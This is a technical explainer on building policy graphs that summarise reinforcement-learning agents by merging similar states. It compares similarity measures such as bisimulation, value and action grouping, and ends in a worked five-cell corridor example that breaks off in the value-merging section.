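# Merging Similar States to Explain an Agent's Behaviour: How the Choice of Similarity Shapes the Summary

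## States, policies and summaries made by merging states

A policy graph is a diagram of how an artificial agent behaves. Each node stands for a group of situations judged to be alike, and each arrow shows how often the agent moved from one group to another. Researchers draw these graphs mainly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward. The resulting decision rule is usually stored in a neural network, whose weights nobody can read as a list of reasons. People can observe the agent's behaviour instead, but it may pass through millions of situations. Merging similar situations makes the record short enough to fit on a page.

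*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found only nine that use a graph in place of an opaque decision rule. Five of the nine compute the graph's nodes by grouping states. Three of these group states using yes-or-no statements that a person fixed in advance, one uses a clustering algorithm, and one uses the agent's action together with the most important features.

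### The vocabulary, with a lawnmower

A robot lawnmower's *state* is everything the analysis records about its situation at one moment: its position, its battery charge, which strips it has cut, and whether the grass is wet. Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as driving forward, turning, or heading for the charging dock. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. If the same state always leads to the same action, the policy is written π(s) = a. Otherwise, it is written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s.

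Suppose the designers award a point for every square metre cut and deduct fifty when the battery dies on the lawn. The *value* of a state is the expected total of future points from that state if the mower keeps following its policy. Most definitions also discount future points, so that a point later counts for less than a point now. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, such as one afternoon's mowing. An *observation* is the part of the state that the mower can detect, which doesn't include wet grass if the mower has no rain sensor.

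Even this machine has many states. A lawn ten metres square, measured to the nearest ten centimetres, has 10,000 positions. Combining these with a hundred battery levels gives a million states, without including any information about the grass.

A *state abstraction* is a function, φ, that assigns every state to one of a smaller number of groups, called *abstract states*. A crude φ for the mower might have four: at the dock, mowing with plenty of charge, away from the dock with a low battery, and stranded. A separate rule, the *similarity measure*, decides which states count as alike, because the definition of a state abstraction doesn't specify what the states in a group must have in common.

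### From trajectories to a graph

Once φ is fixed, the maker records the group of every state in the trajectories and builds the graph by counting. Suppose 50 recorded steps fall in the group "battery low, away from the dock". The mower headed for the dock in 40 of them and kept mowing in 10, so the group's action frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. After 30 of the 50 steps the mower was still in the same group, after 15 it was at the dock, and after 5 it was stranded, so the transition arrows have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The maker repeats this for every group, then gives each node a human-readable label.

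In symbols, let w_i(s) be the share of the visits to group i that fell on the particular state s, so that the shares within a group add up to one. The frequency of action a in group i is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid i) = \sum_{s \in i} w_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

and the frequency of moving from group i to group j is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \sum_{s \in i} w_i(s) \sum_{s' \in j} P_\pi(s' \mid s)$$

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the agent, following its policy, goes from s to s′ in one step. With recorded frequencies in place of the true probabilities, the two formulas give back exactly the counts above. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define group-to-group transitions in the same way, one action at a time, and allow any weights that add up to one within a group. A policy graph takes its weights from the record, so the states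 that the agent visits most dominate the node.

Both quantities are averages over member states, so they may not describe any individual member. Suppose the ten steps of continued mowing all happened within two metres of the dock, where the mower always finishes its strip first, and the other forty happened farther out, where it always turns for home. The mower's distance from the dock fully determines its choice, but the node shows it turning for home 80% of the time and continuing to mow 20% of the time. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) reports the same problem in summaries of agents playing Atari video games. If one group contains several "real" states, a nearly deterministic agent appears to choose at random.

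Following several arrows in a row requires a further assumption, the *Markov assumption*, that the next abstract state depends only on the present one and not on how the agent got there. This can introduce error, because a mower that has just left the dock and one that has been out for an hour may share a node but have different futures. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted some error in making this assumption and reported that it worked well in practice.

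*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this recipe to summarise recordings of robot arms at work. The method takes an *embedding* of every time step, which is the list of numbers the robot's own network uses to represent what it observes, and averages it over a short sliding window to reduce noise. It compresses these lists to fewer numbers, clusters them, and collapses each unbroken stretch in one cluster into a single segment. It then counts the moves between segments, with extra nodes for the start, success and failure. To label the clusters, a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) writes a caption for a sheet of sample frames from each cluster and revises it in a second pass.

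Collapsing the stretches removes every arrow from a node to itself, which changes the probabilities on the remaining arrows. Of the 50 low-battery steps, 20 left the group, 15 for the dock and 5 for a dead battery. Without the self-arrow, the probabilities are 75 percent for the dock and 25 percent for "stranded". With it, "stranded" is 10 percent, or 5 of all 50 steps. Both figures for "stranded" are correct, since 25 percent is the risk per episode of low battery and 10 percent is the risk per step.

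Bauer and colleagues are unsure whether the Markov assumption holds for their robots, and offer a tree as an alternative. Each node in the tree is a whole history of behaviours, so two runs that visit the same behaviours in a different order stay separate. The drawback is that the tree grows with every new ordering.

### What the maker decides

The most important choice is the similarity measure. It may use *predicates*, which are human-readable yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the battery is low". Two states are then similar if the same predicates are true of both, or if they differ on only a few. Other measures compare the agent's actions, the states' values or their embeddings. Theorists have sorted the possibilities into formal classes, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five of them.

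*Coarseness* is how few groups the summary uses. Bauer and colleagues treat the number as a matter of how much detail the user wants. Zahavy and colleagues searched between 15 and 25 groups for their Atari agents, because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. *Taxi* (2026) draws the same language-model agents twice, with eight behaviours and with 29. Some algorithms determine the number themselves. The one in *Divergent Paths* (2026), also for language-model agents, finds dense clusters of at least five steps and puts all the remaining steps into one extra group, though they may have nothing else in common.

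The sample of trajectories matters because the graph contains only recorded behaviour. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) ask for a representative sample and point out that the critical states, which people most want explained, are often rare. They also advise keeping the raw recordings, since a new question may require grouping the states differently. Topin and Veloso reuse data from training, which includes the behaviour of earlier versions of the agent, so they first discard every step on which the finished policy would have acted differently.

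The labels given to merged states can mislead. When states are grouped by predicates, the predicates that define a group also describe it. A cluster of embeddings has no such description, so a person or model has to caption it by interpreting a handful of samples. Automatic predicates can mislead too. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of "sugar high", where an algorithm has set the line between high and low at an arbitrary number.

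Two procedures for forming the groups recur in this literature. One, *K-means clustering*, starts from states represented as points (lists of numbers). The user picks a number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. These steps reduce the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. The result depends on where the centres start, so Zahavy and colleagues ran the clustering many times and chose among the results. They also changed the assignment rule so that a state joins a group only if its neighbours in time lie close to the same centre, which prevents the summary from switching rapidly between nodes.

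*Top-down splitting* starts with large groups of states and divides them. In Topin and Veloso's version, the algorithm first separates states by the action the agent takes, then looks within each group for the yes-or-no feature that makes the largest difference to value. A feature's score is the gap between the average value with it and without it, multiplied by √(p₀p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature. If half the "drive forward" states have a low battery, and the average value is 10 points in those states and 40 in the rest, battery scores 30 × 0.5 = 15. If half the states have wet grass, and the average value is 24 with it and 26 without it, wet grass scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The algorithm therefore splits on battery, recomputes the scores, and repeats until no feature in any group scores above a threshold. The threshold determines how coarse the summary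 is, and each group can be described by its features.

### Nearby and similar

K-means groups points that are close together, so its usefulness depends on what distance measures in its input. Two states are *nearby* if their pixels or coordinates are close, but an explanation needs states that are *similar*, meaning that the agent acts alike in them or that the same things follow from them. Nearby states may not be similar. For example, a mower on one side of a hedge is ten centimetres from the spot on the other side but perhaps forty moves away from it.

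Zahavy and colleagues illustrate the gap with Seaquest, a 1983 Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots at sharks and enemy vessels, and picks up divers. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, and the submarine must surface before it runs out. Surfacing refills the oxygen if a diver is aboard, but otherwise the player loses a life. (Surfacing with one to five divers also removes one of them, according to the rules published by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software for running these games.) A few pixels on the screen show whether a diver is aboard.

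Suppose two frames show the submarine just below the surface with its air almost gone, and differ only in those few pixels. By pixel distance, they are closer to each other than either is to a frame in which a shark has crossed the screen. A summary that merges states by pixel distance will very probably put them in one node. Surfacing from that node will look like a gamble that sometimes refills the tank and sometimes kills, although the outcome is already determined by what those pixels show, which the merge has discarded. Moving the shark may change many pixels without affecting the result of surfacing.

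Zahavy and colleagues found that the trained agent also made this distinction. It had learned not to surface completely without a diver, and to go up to refuel with one aboard. But its value estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and did not rise when it had collected a diver. Merging states with similar value estimates would therefore risk joining the two situations again, this time for a reason unrelated to pixels.

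The same work includes a simpler case, in which an agent in a maze must reach a ball and return. Its state is two coordinates plus a bit that records whether it has reached the ball. The outward and return routes overlap, so clustering states by their coordinates mixes the two journeys, and the resulting graph cannot explain why the agent moves in opposite directions from the same place. The researchers then mirrored the coordinates of every state after the agent reached the ball, which put the return journey on a separate part of the map. The same kind of clustering then produced groups that matched what the agent was doing.

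### Faithful to what, and readable for whom

*Faithfulness* is how well a summary matches what the agent does. One measure of it is *action fidelity*, the share of the agent's actual actions that the summary predicts correctly. If the summary predicts the most common action in each group, its prediction for the low-battery node above is correct 40 times in 50. *Readability* is how easily a person can understand the summary and use it correctly, which depends on the number of nodes and arrows and on whether that person understands the labels. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call the mental effort involved cognitive load. They see an advantage in merged-state summaries because the reader has only two things to understand, the similarity measure and the model built on it. A reader who does not know the measure therefore lacks half of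 the explanation.

Readability and faithfulness conflict most visibly at the extremes. A graph with a single node is easy to read but shows only how often the mower drives forward, while a graph with a million nodes loses no detail but is too large to read. More groups do not always make the graph more faithful, however. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that a finer description spreads the same recordings over more states, so each frequency is based on fewer visits and is less reliable. With a short record, a fine-grained graph can be both hard to read and wrong about the next run.

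Faithfulness in this sense concerns only behaviour. Milani and colleagues, discussing graphs extracted from networks with memory, warn that an agent may act as though it were following the extracted graph but work differently inside.

State abstraction is older than these explanations, and most of its theory is about making planning and learning faster. Abel and colleagues merge states because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things in the world, so planning or learning over all of them takes too long. They judge a merge by how much reward an agent loses if it plans with the merged states and acts in the original environment. Topin and Veloso merge states after learning is over, to describe the transitions that occur under one particular policy.

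The difference matters when the agent performs poorly. An abstraction for learning may merge two states because the same action is best in both. If the trained agent takes that action in one state but makes a serious mistake in the other, the merge hides the mistake that someone inspecting the agent would want to find. Conversely, a description of the agent's behaviour can omit a feature that is vital to good play but that this agent ignores, without losing any action fidelity.

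Graphs with the same structure may leave out different information. *RewardFlow* (2026) builds a graph from the runs of language-model agents, with shared states as nodes and actions on the arrows, to estimate rewards for further training. It excludes invalid actions before tracing any paths. That makes sense for estimating rewards, but a person trying to understand the agent would probably want to see how often and where it attempts invalid actions.

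## What theory guarantees for each kind of similarity

Most theorems about merged states concern planners, which are algorithms that compute a policy from known rewards and transition probabilities. The theorems address whether a planner can still find a good policy when given only the groups. They also use the *action value* Q(s, a), the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Q* is the action value under the best possible policy.

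### Five classes, from finest to coarsest

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted earlier methods into five classes according to what the states in a group must have in common. They summarised the consequences in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The table runs from the strictest condition to the loosest. Q-learning, in the last column, estimates action values from experience.

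| What states in a group share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chance of entering each group, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
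| The best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | May never settle, but its top-rated actions are optimal |
| The best action only | Can return a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

The classes are nested, so any grouping that meets one condition also meets every condition below it. Walsh, Li and Littman show how this affects the number of groups in a small grid world whose states also include a colour and a counter, each with d possible settings. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the present colour, so a grouping by optimal action values must distinguish colours. But changing the colour is never the best move, so a grouping by best action and its value needs only the two coordinates. The best action alone depends on just one coordinate. The number of groups falls from the order of d² to d and then to a constant, but a planner that uses the grouping by best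 action alone gets a suboptimal policy.

Planning can fail even when every state in a group has the same best action. Suppose a lawnmower can turn in or carry on in each of two states, A and B. In A, turning in earns 10 points and ends the run, while carrying on earns 7 and leads to B. In B, turning in earns 2, carrying on earns 1, and both end the run. Turning in is best in both states, so the loosest class allows the merge. With equal weights, turning in from the merged state earns 6 points on average. Carrying on earns 4 and leads back to the merged state half the time, so the planner calculates that always carrying on earns 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points. It therefore chooses to carry on, which is wrong in both A and B.

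A policy that chooses one action for each of these groups can still be optimal, since each group has an action that suits all its states. But planning with numbers averaged over each group may not find that policy. This is presumably why *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) lists a value loss of zero for this class in a table and states a few pages later that the class does not always preserve the optimal policy.

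A person reading a policy graph would rank the classes differently. If the agent always takes the best action, a node from the loosest class correctly predicts the agent's action in every member state, so action fidelity is perfect. But trained agents are often not optimal, and three of the five classes are defined by optimal behaviour. Explaining a particular agent therefore requires substituting that agent's own values or actions, and the guarantees in the table may not hold after this substitution.

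### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Groups in the strictest class satisfy *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and gives both the same chance of entering each group, where the groups themselves consist of bisimilar states. The definition is circular, and Thomas Dean and Robert Givan's algorithm of 1997 deals with this by starting with groups that are too large. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, set it out in three steps:

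1. Put two states in the same group if every action earns the same reward in both.
2. Test each group for stability. A group is stable if, for any two of its states s and t, every action a and every group C,

$$\sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid t, a)$$

3. Split each unstable group into parts that pass the test, and return to step 2, because a split can make other groups unstable.

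T is the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action. The algorithm separates two states only when it finds a difference between them, so it stops at the largest groups that satisfy the definition.

Abel uses a wide hallway as an example of a problem with an irrelevant coordinate. If the hallway is ten squares long and four wide, with a reward for stepping forward out of the far end, step 1 gives two groups, the last row and the other nine rows. The larger group is unstable because stepping forward leads into the last row only from the ninth row. The ninth row splits off, then the eighth, and so on. After eight splits, every row is its own group and the algorithm stops. Squares that differ only in sideways position stay together, so the forty squares are reduced to ten groups.

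Pineau and colleagues observe that such exact matches may be very rare in an ordinary problem but are common once a designer has divided it into subtasks, each with only a few actions. They used the algorithm in the controller of Pearl, a robot assistant in a nursing home near Pittsburgh. The controller fixes the policy for the lower subtasks before it merges states for the higher ones. Once the policy for answering requests for information is fixed, for example, the level above can treat all such requests alike. Fixing part of the policy allows larger groups of states than would be possible if the abstraction had to be correct for every policy.

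Bisimulation itself does not depend on what the agent does. Suppose a trained agent in the hallway drifts left whenever it starts on the left side and right whenever it starts on the right. Bisimulation still merges each row into a single group, and the group's node makes the agent appear to drift left or right at random.

### When a merged chain is still Markov

Once the policy is fixed, the agent's movement between states is a *Markov chain*. Its transition probabilities, P_π(s′ | s), determine the arrows in a policy graph. The stability test reduces to a condition that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called *lumpability* in their 1960 textbook on Markov chains. A chain is lumpable for a set of groups if, for any two groups i and j, every state in i has the same probability of moving into j. The merged chain then satisfies the Markov assumption wherever the agent starts.

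A short argument shows why averaging fails otherwise. Let group i consist of states s and t, which move into group j with probabilities p and q, and let w_h be the probability that the agent is in s, given that it is in group i with history h. Then

$$\Pr(\text{next in } j \mid \text{now in } i, \text{ history } h) = w_h\,p + (1 - w_h)\,q$$

If p = q, the history doesn't affect the probability of moving into j. If they differ, an agent moves into j with probability p when it starts in s and q when it starts in t, so no single probability on the arrow is right for both.

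The graph becomes misleading when a reader follows several arrows in a row. Suppose half of the mower's trips home with a low battery last one step and the other half last three. Two of every four recorded steps in the low-battery node leave it, so the arrow back to the node and the arrow out of it each correctly have a weight of 0.5. But if a reader treats the graph as a Markov chain, it implies that a quarter of the trips last at least three steps, when half do, and that one in eight lasts four or more, which never happens.

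Partition refinement could be used to draw a policy graph in which each node gives the correct action probabilities for all its members and every path has the correct probability. The procedure would first group states in which the agent has the same action probabilities, instead of states with the same rewards, and then split the groups until the agent's own chain is lumpable. Topin and Veloso's top-down splitting also starts from the agent's actions, but it then splits by value, so it doesn't guarantee correct path probabilities. The exact version of partition refinement is practical for small finite machines, such as those that researchers extract from networks with memory. In a network that reacts slightly to every pixel, hardly any two states would have exactly the same action probabilities.

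### From an exact test to a distance

Exact tests are brittle. If one state leads to the dock with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.88, bisimulation separates them however alike they are in other respects. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the test with a distance. In its simplest form it is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + c\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big)$$

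where R is the reward and c is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later differences count for less. W_d is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of possible next states, also known as the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance. Picture each set of probabilities as sand heaped on the states. W_d is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, when moving a unit of sand from state x to state y costs d(x, y).

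For the two states above, suppose the only other outcome is a dead battery, the rewards match, and "docked" and "stranded" are 50 apart. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.02 of the probability a distance of 50, so the distributions are 0.02 × 50 = 1 apart. With c = 0.9, the two states are 0.9 apart.

The formula contains d on both sides. One way to solve it is to start with a distance of zero between all states and apply the formula repeatedly, which takes one more future step into account each time. The smallest solution is the *bisimulation metric*. It is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005) extends this result to infinitely many states. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If c is at least as large as γ, the distance also limits how much two states'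 optimal values can differ, so merging states that are close together cannot combine states with very different optimal values.

The calculation is slow. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) gives a worst-case running time of order |S|³ log |S| for a single Wasserstein distance, where |S| is the number of states. The method computes one such distance for every pair of states and every action in each round, so a thousand states require about half a million distances per action in each round.

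### Distances tied to one policy

For explaining an agent, the maximum over actions is a drawback. A mower beside a pond could drive into it, so the metric puts that state far from an otherwise identical one on open lawn, even if this mower always turns away. Pablo Castro proposed a version in 2020 that considers only what happens under a given policy:

$$d_\pi(s,t) = |R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big)$$

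Here R_π(s) is the average reward for the policy's next action in s. This distance is closer to what a policy graph needs, because it compares the futures the agent actually brings about. But it compares only rewards and destinations, not the actions themselves. If the mower passes a flowerbed on the left from one state and on the right from another, with the same reward and destination, the two states are at distance zero even though the agent takes opposite actions in them.

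Agents that take camera images as input have too many states to calculate these metrics exactly. Researchers instead train an encoder, a network that turns each observation into an embedding, so that distances between embeddings approximate one of the metrics. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method, DBC, can produce embeddings that grow very large or become nearly identical, and it assumes that next states follow a bell curve. Another method, MICo, avoids that assumption by using sampled next states.

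Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five of these methods on simulated control tasks with irrelevant noise added to the observations, such as video playing behind the robot. In theory, the original bisimulation metric removes this noise completely, since two observations that differ only in their background are at distance zero. The policy-dependent version does the same if the policy ignores the noise. MICo generally doesn't, unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic. The policy-dependent metric would be useful for explaining an agent because it can show when the agent responds to the background, which the original metric hides.

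The experiments covered 34 tasks and 370 combinations of task and noise. Luo and colleagues measured both reward and how well each encoder filtered out the distractions. Two baselines without a metric did surprisingly well. SimSR led on the tasks without images, but its success came largely from two ingredients other than its metric, an extra objective of predicting the next embedding and a rescaling of the features. When the researchers trained encoders on the metric objective alone, its benefit was marginal.

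Luo and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a network trained "with a bisimulation metric" has learned that metric. The theorems apply to a cluster of the network's embeddings only to the extent that the learned distances match the true ones. The results don't show whether such clusters would make good summaries, because Luo and colleagues did not draw policy graphs from the embeddings.

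### How much value a loose merge can cost

Abel and colleagues bounded the value lost by planning with groups of states that agree only approximately. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and states in the same group have optimal values that differ by at most ε for every action, planning with the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value from any state.

The proof first shows that action values computed from the groups are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The action that looks best in a group can therefore be worse than the best action by at most twice that amount. The agent may make this mistake at every step, so summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

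Abel and colleagues proved similar bounds for three other similarity measures. Each has the form 2εη, with these values of η for n groups and m actions:

| States may merge if they agree to within ε on | η |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Rewards, and the chance of entering each group | (1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)² |
| Each action's share of the summed action values | (m/(1 − γ) + k)/(1 − γ)² |
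| The same shares, after exponentiating the values | (m/(1 − γ) + k + εk)/(1 − γ)² |

The last two kinds of similarity require the totals used to compute the shares to differ by at most kε. The bound in the second row originally had (1 − γ)³ in the denominator, but Abel's thesis reports that Taïga and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and improved the bound.

These guarantees are weak in practice. With γ = 0.95, as in the experiments of Abel and colleagues, the first bound is 800ε. No policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. In a simulated taxi task with 626 states, merging states lost no value until ε reached about 0.025, after which the reward dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task's single goal, since the taxi earns nothing once the groups merge states it must tell apart to reach that goal. The harm from a given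 ε depends on the environment, and in a randomly generated problem with 100 states, where many policies are nearly optimal, the loss grew smoothly.

Approximate agreement also makes the groups harder to form. State A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. Finding the fewest groups in which every pair of states is within ε is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Abel avoids this problem by cutting the range of values into fixed buckets of width ε and merging states whose action values all fall in the same buckets. The value bound still holds and the calculation is fast. But two almost identical states on either side of a boundary end up in different groups, and with m actions there can be up to 2ᵐ times as many groups as necessary.

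### A good abstraction that defeats a learner

A bound on value loss guarantees that a good policy exists for the groups, but Abel gives an example in which a learner that uses the groups never finds it. Three states are in a row, and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. Staying in the third state earns the maximum reward, and staying in either of the others earns 0.001. The first two states have similar optimal action values, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows them to merge. The merge itself loses no value, since moving right is best in both.

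The learner is R-Max, an algorithm that treats each action as promising until it has tried that action a set number of times. It breaks ties by going through left, right and stay in order. From the first state, left does nothing, right leads to the second state, and stay keeps it there. The next left takes it back to the first state. Because the states are merged into one, R-Max counts all these attempts together and never moves right twice in a row, so it never reaches the third state. Once it has tried every action often enough, its learned model has no exit from the merged state, and it keeps earning only 0.001 per step. Abel also ran the example, averaging 50 runs of 250 steps, and R-Max with merged states fell far short of good behaviour.

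The cause is how the states inside a group are weighted. A planner's merged model uses fixed weights, but a learner's weights depend on where its current policy takes it, so they change as it learns. The arrows of a policy graph also depend on the policy. A graph drawn from R-Max's recordings would show the merged node leading only to itself, even after "right", and a reader could easily conclude that the third state is out of reach. Because the graph describes where the agent went under its own policy, it is unreliable evidence about what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

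### Merging as compression

In the methods so far, the similarity measure determines the number of groups. In 2019 Abel and four co-authors instead used *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that studies how short a message can be for a given level of error. The "rate" is the amount of information the groups keep about the state, and the "distortion" is the error that results. Each level of error has a minimum rate, so the best possible summaries form a curve, and choosing a weight β sets the point on that curve.

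Their method takes a demonstrator with a known policy π and looks for groups that make the following quantity small:

$$H(S_\phi) + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big) \Big]$$

H(S_φ) is the entropy of the groups, the average number of bits needed to record which group the agent is in. For four equally common groups, it is two bits. The second term is an average over states, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits them. In each state, D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the group's action probabilities describe the demonstrator's. The algorithm sets a group's probabilities to the visit-weighted average over its members, which is also how a policy graph computes its action frequencies. Abel presents this objective as a tractable substitute for the one of real interest, the number of groups plus β times the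 lost value. The substitute is arguably more useful for explanation, since it measures how well the groups describe a particular agent's actions.

In the lawnmower's low-battery node, distance from the dock decides whether it turns for home (80% of steps) or mows (20%). Merging near and far states adds 0.72 bits of error per step in the node. Splitting the node by distance removes that error but requires 0.72 more bits to record the group, so the split is worthwhile only if β is above 1. The same threshold applies to any split that fully separates a deterministic agent's actions.

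Abel's experiments agree with this calculation. In a grid of four connected rooms, with a demonstrator that acted at random 5% of the time, the algorithm produced a single group at β = 0 and lost about 0.45 in value. By β = 1, the groups supported a policy almost as good as the demonstrator's, and one example had four groups that roughly corresponded to directions of movement. At β = 20, the algorithm produced many more groups but no further gain in value.

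Two groups were enough for a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's, though such a policy may choose at random within a group. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "up" and "right" can reach the top right corner of an open room without wasting a step, but a person who knows only that rule will mispredict half of its moves.

Because the error is averaged over visits, a state that the agent enters once in ten thousand steps contributes almost nothing to it, so the method can merge that state with a very different one and barely increase the error. The bounds of Abel and colleagues hold in every state, however rare, but they limit lost reward rather than wrong predictions about the agent.

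### Planning loss and prediction error

A small error of one kind doesn't guarantee a small error of the other. Suppose a robot can pass a tree equally well on either side, and its network steers it left under cloud and right in sunshine. If the weather affects nothing else, the cloudy and sunny states are bisimilar, and merging them doesn't make a planner's plans any worse. But if both kinds of weather are equally common, the merged node predicts only half of the robot's actions. Conversely, merging the lawnmower states A and B gives a node that predicts every action of an optimal mower but misleads a planner.

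One result in Abel's thesis applies to a reader's predictions, although Abel proved it for another purpose. If two policies' action probabilities differ by at most Δ in every state, summed over actions, then their probabilities of being in each state after t steps differ by at most tΔ, summed over states. If one policy is the agent's and the other is the averaged policy shown in the graph, this limits the error in a reader's forecast, provided the reader knows the true effect of each action in each state. A policy graph gives only averaged transitions, so the error can be larger than this bound.

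The bound is also loose. Near the dock, the low-battery mower always keeps mowing, but its node gives that action a probability of 0.2, so Δ is at least 1.6. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, and the bound exceeds that at the second step.

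## One small agent summarised under several similarity measures

The agent below is small enough to check by hand, so we can compare similarity measures on it directly. It was constructed for illustration rather than trained. Its maze is a simplified version of the one in which Zahavy and colleagues' agent fetches a ball and returns.

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and walks right, picks up a ball on reaching cell 4, walks back and stops at cell 0. Each step costs one point, with no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. A run contains eight decisions:

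| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carrying the ball | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Action | right | right | right | right | left | left | left | left |
| Value | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Every run is identical, so one recording is enough. Each node predicts the most common action among its states, so a node whose states are split evenly between two actions predicts correctly half the time. Each graph also has a separate end node that leads only to itself, an idea taken from Topin and Veloso. This node distinguishes finishing at cell 0 from starting there.

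### Merging by position

With one node per cell, the graph has five nodes. The agent makes one decision in cell 0 and one in cell 4, and the graph predicts both correctly. In each of cells 1, 2 and 3, the agent goes right once and left once, so the node gives right and left equal probability and predicts one of the two decisions correctly. Action fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 5/8.

A reader who follows the arrows as a Markov chain makes a larger mistake. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the chances of reaching cell 4 before the end of the run, starting from cells 1, 2 and 3. From cell 1, half the moves lead to cell 2 and the other half end the run, so

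$$h_1 = \tfrac12 h_2, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_3, \qquad h_3 = \tfrac12 h_2 + \tfrac12$$

The first two equations give h₂ = 2h₁ and h₃ = 3h₁. The third then becomes 3h₁ = h₁ + ½, so h₁ = 1/4. The first move always leads from cell 0 to cell 1, so the reader would conclude that the agent reaches the ball in one run out of four, when in fact it always reaches it. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* treats the same chain as a "drunkard's walk" between a home at corner 0 and a bar at corner 4, and also finds a probability of 1/4 of reaching the bar from corner 1.

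Comparing average run lengths would not expose the error. If L₀ to L₄ are the average numbers of steps left according to the chain, then L₀ = 1 + L₁, L₁ = 1 + ½L₂, L₂ = 1 + ½L₁ + ½L₃, L₃ = 1 + ½L₂ + ½L₄ and L₄ = 1 + L₃. The solution is 8, 7, 12, 15 and 16, so the average run from the start has eight steps, as in the recording. But half of the chain's runs last only two steps, and the other half average 14. Any graph built by counting complete runs reproduces the average length, because the counts into and out of each node balance.

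### Merging by action

Merging by action gives two nodes, "right" and "left", with four states each. Fidelity is 8/8, as it must be with any agent that always takes the same action in the same state. The measure is partly circular, because finding the node for a new state requires first getting the agent's action there.

Three of the four "right" decisions lead to another "right" and one leads to "left", so the chain gives a 1/4 chance of turning at each step. The probability of exactly four steps right is

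$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^3 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac{27}{256} \approx 11\%$$

The chain turns too early in 1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58% of runs. In another (3/4)⁴ ≈ 32%, it takes more than four steps to the right, which the corridor has no room for. The return leg has the same probabilities, so both legs have the correct length in about 1.1% of runs.

A summary can have perfect fidelity and still give these bad forecasts because the fidelity test starts each prediction from the agent's true state. A reader forecasting a whole run must predict each step from the previous node alone.

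### Merging by value

The goal of k-means is to split the eight values into groups with the smallest total squared distance from their means. Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017) note in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* that when each state has a single number, the best groups are unbroken intervals. The total squared distance for a group of n consecutive whole numbers is n(n² − 1)/12, which gives 0, 0.5, 2, 5 and 10 for groups of one to five values.

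With two groups, the best split is four and four, which has a total squared error of 5 + 5 = 10, compared with 12 for three and five. The boundary falls between −5 and −4, where the agent turns, so fidelity is 8/8.

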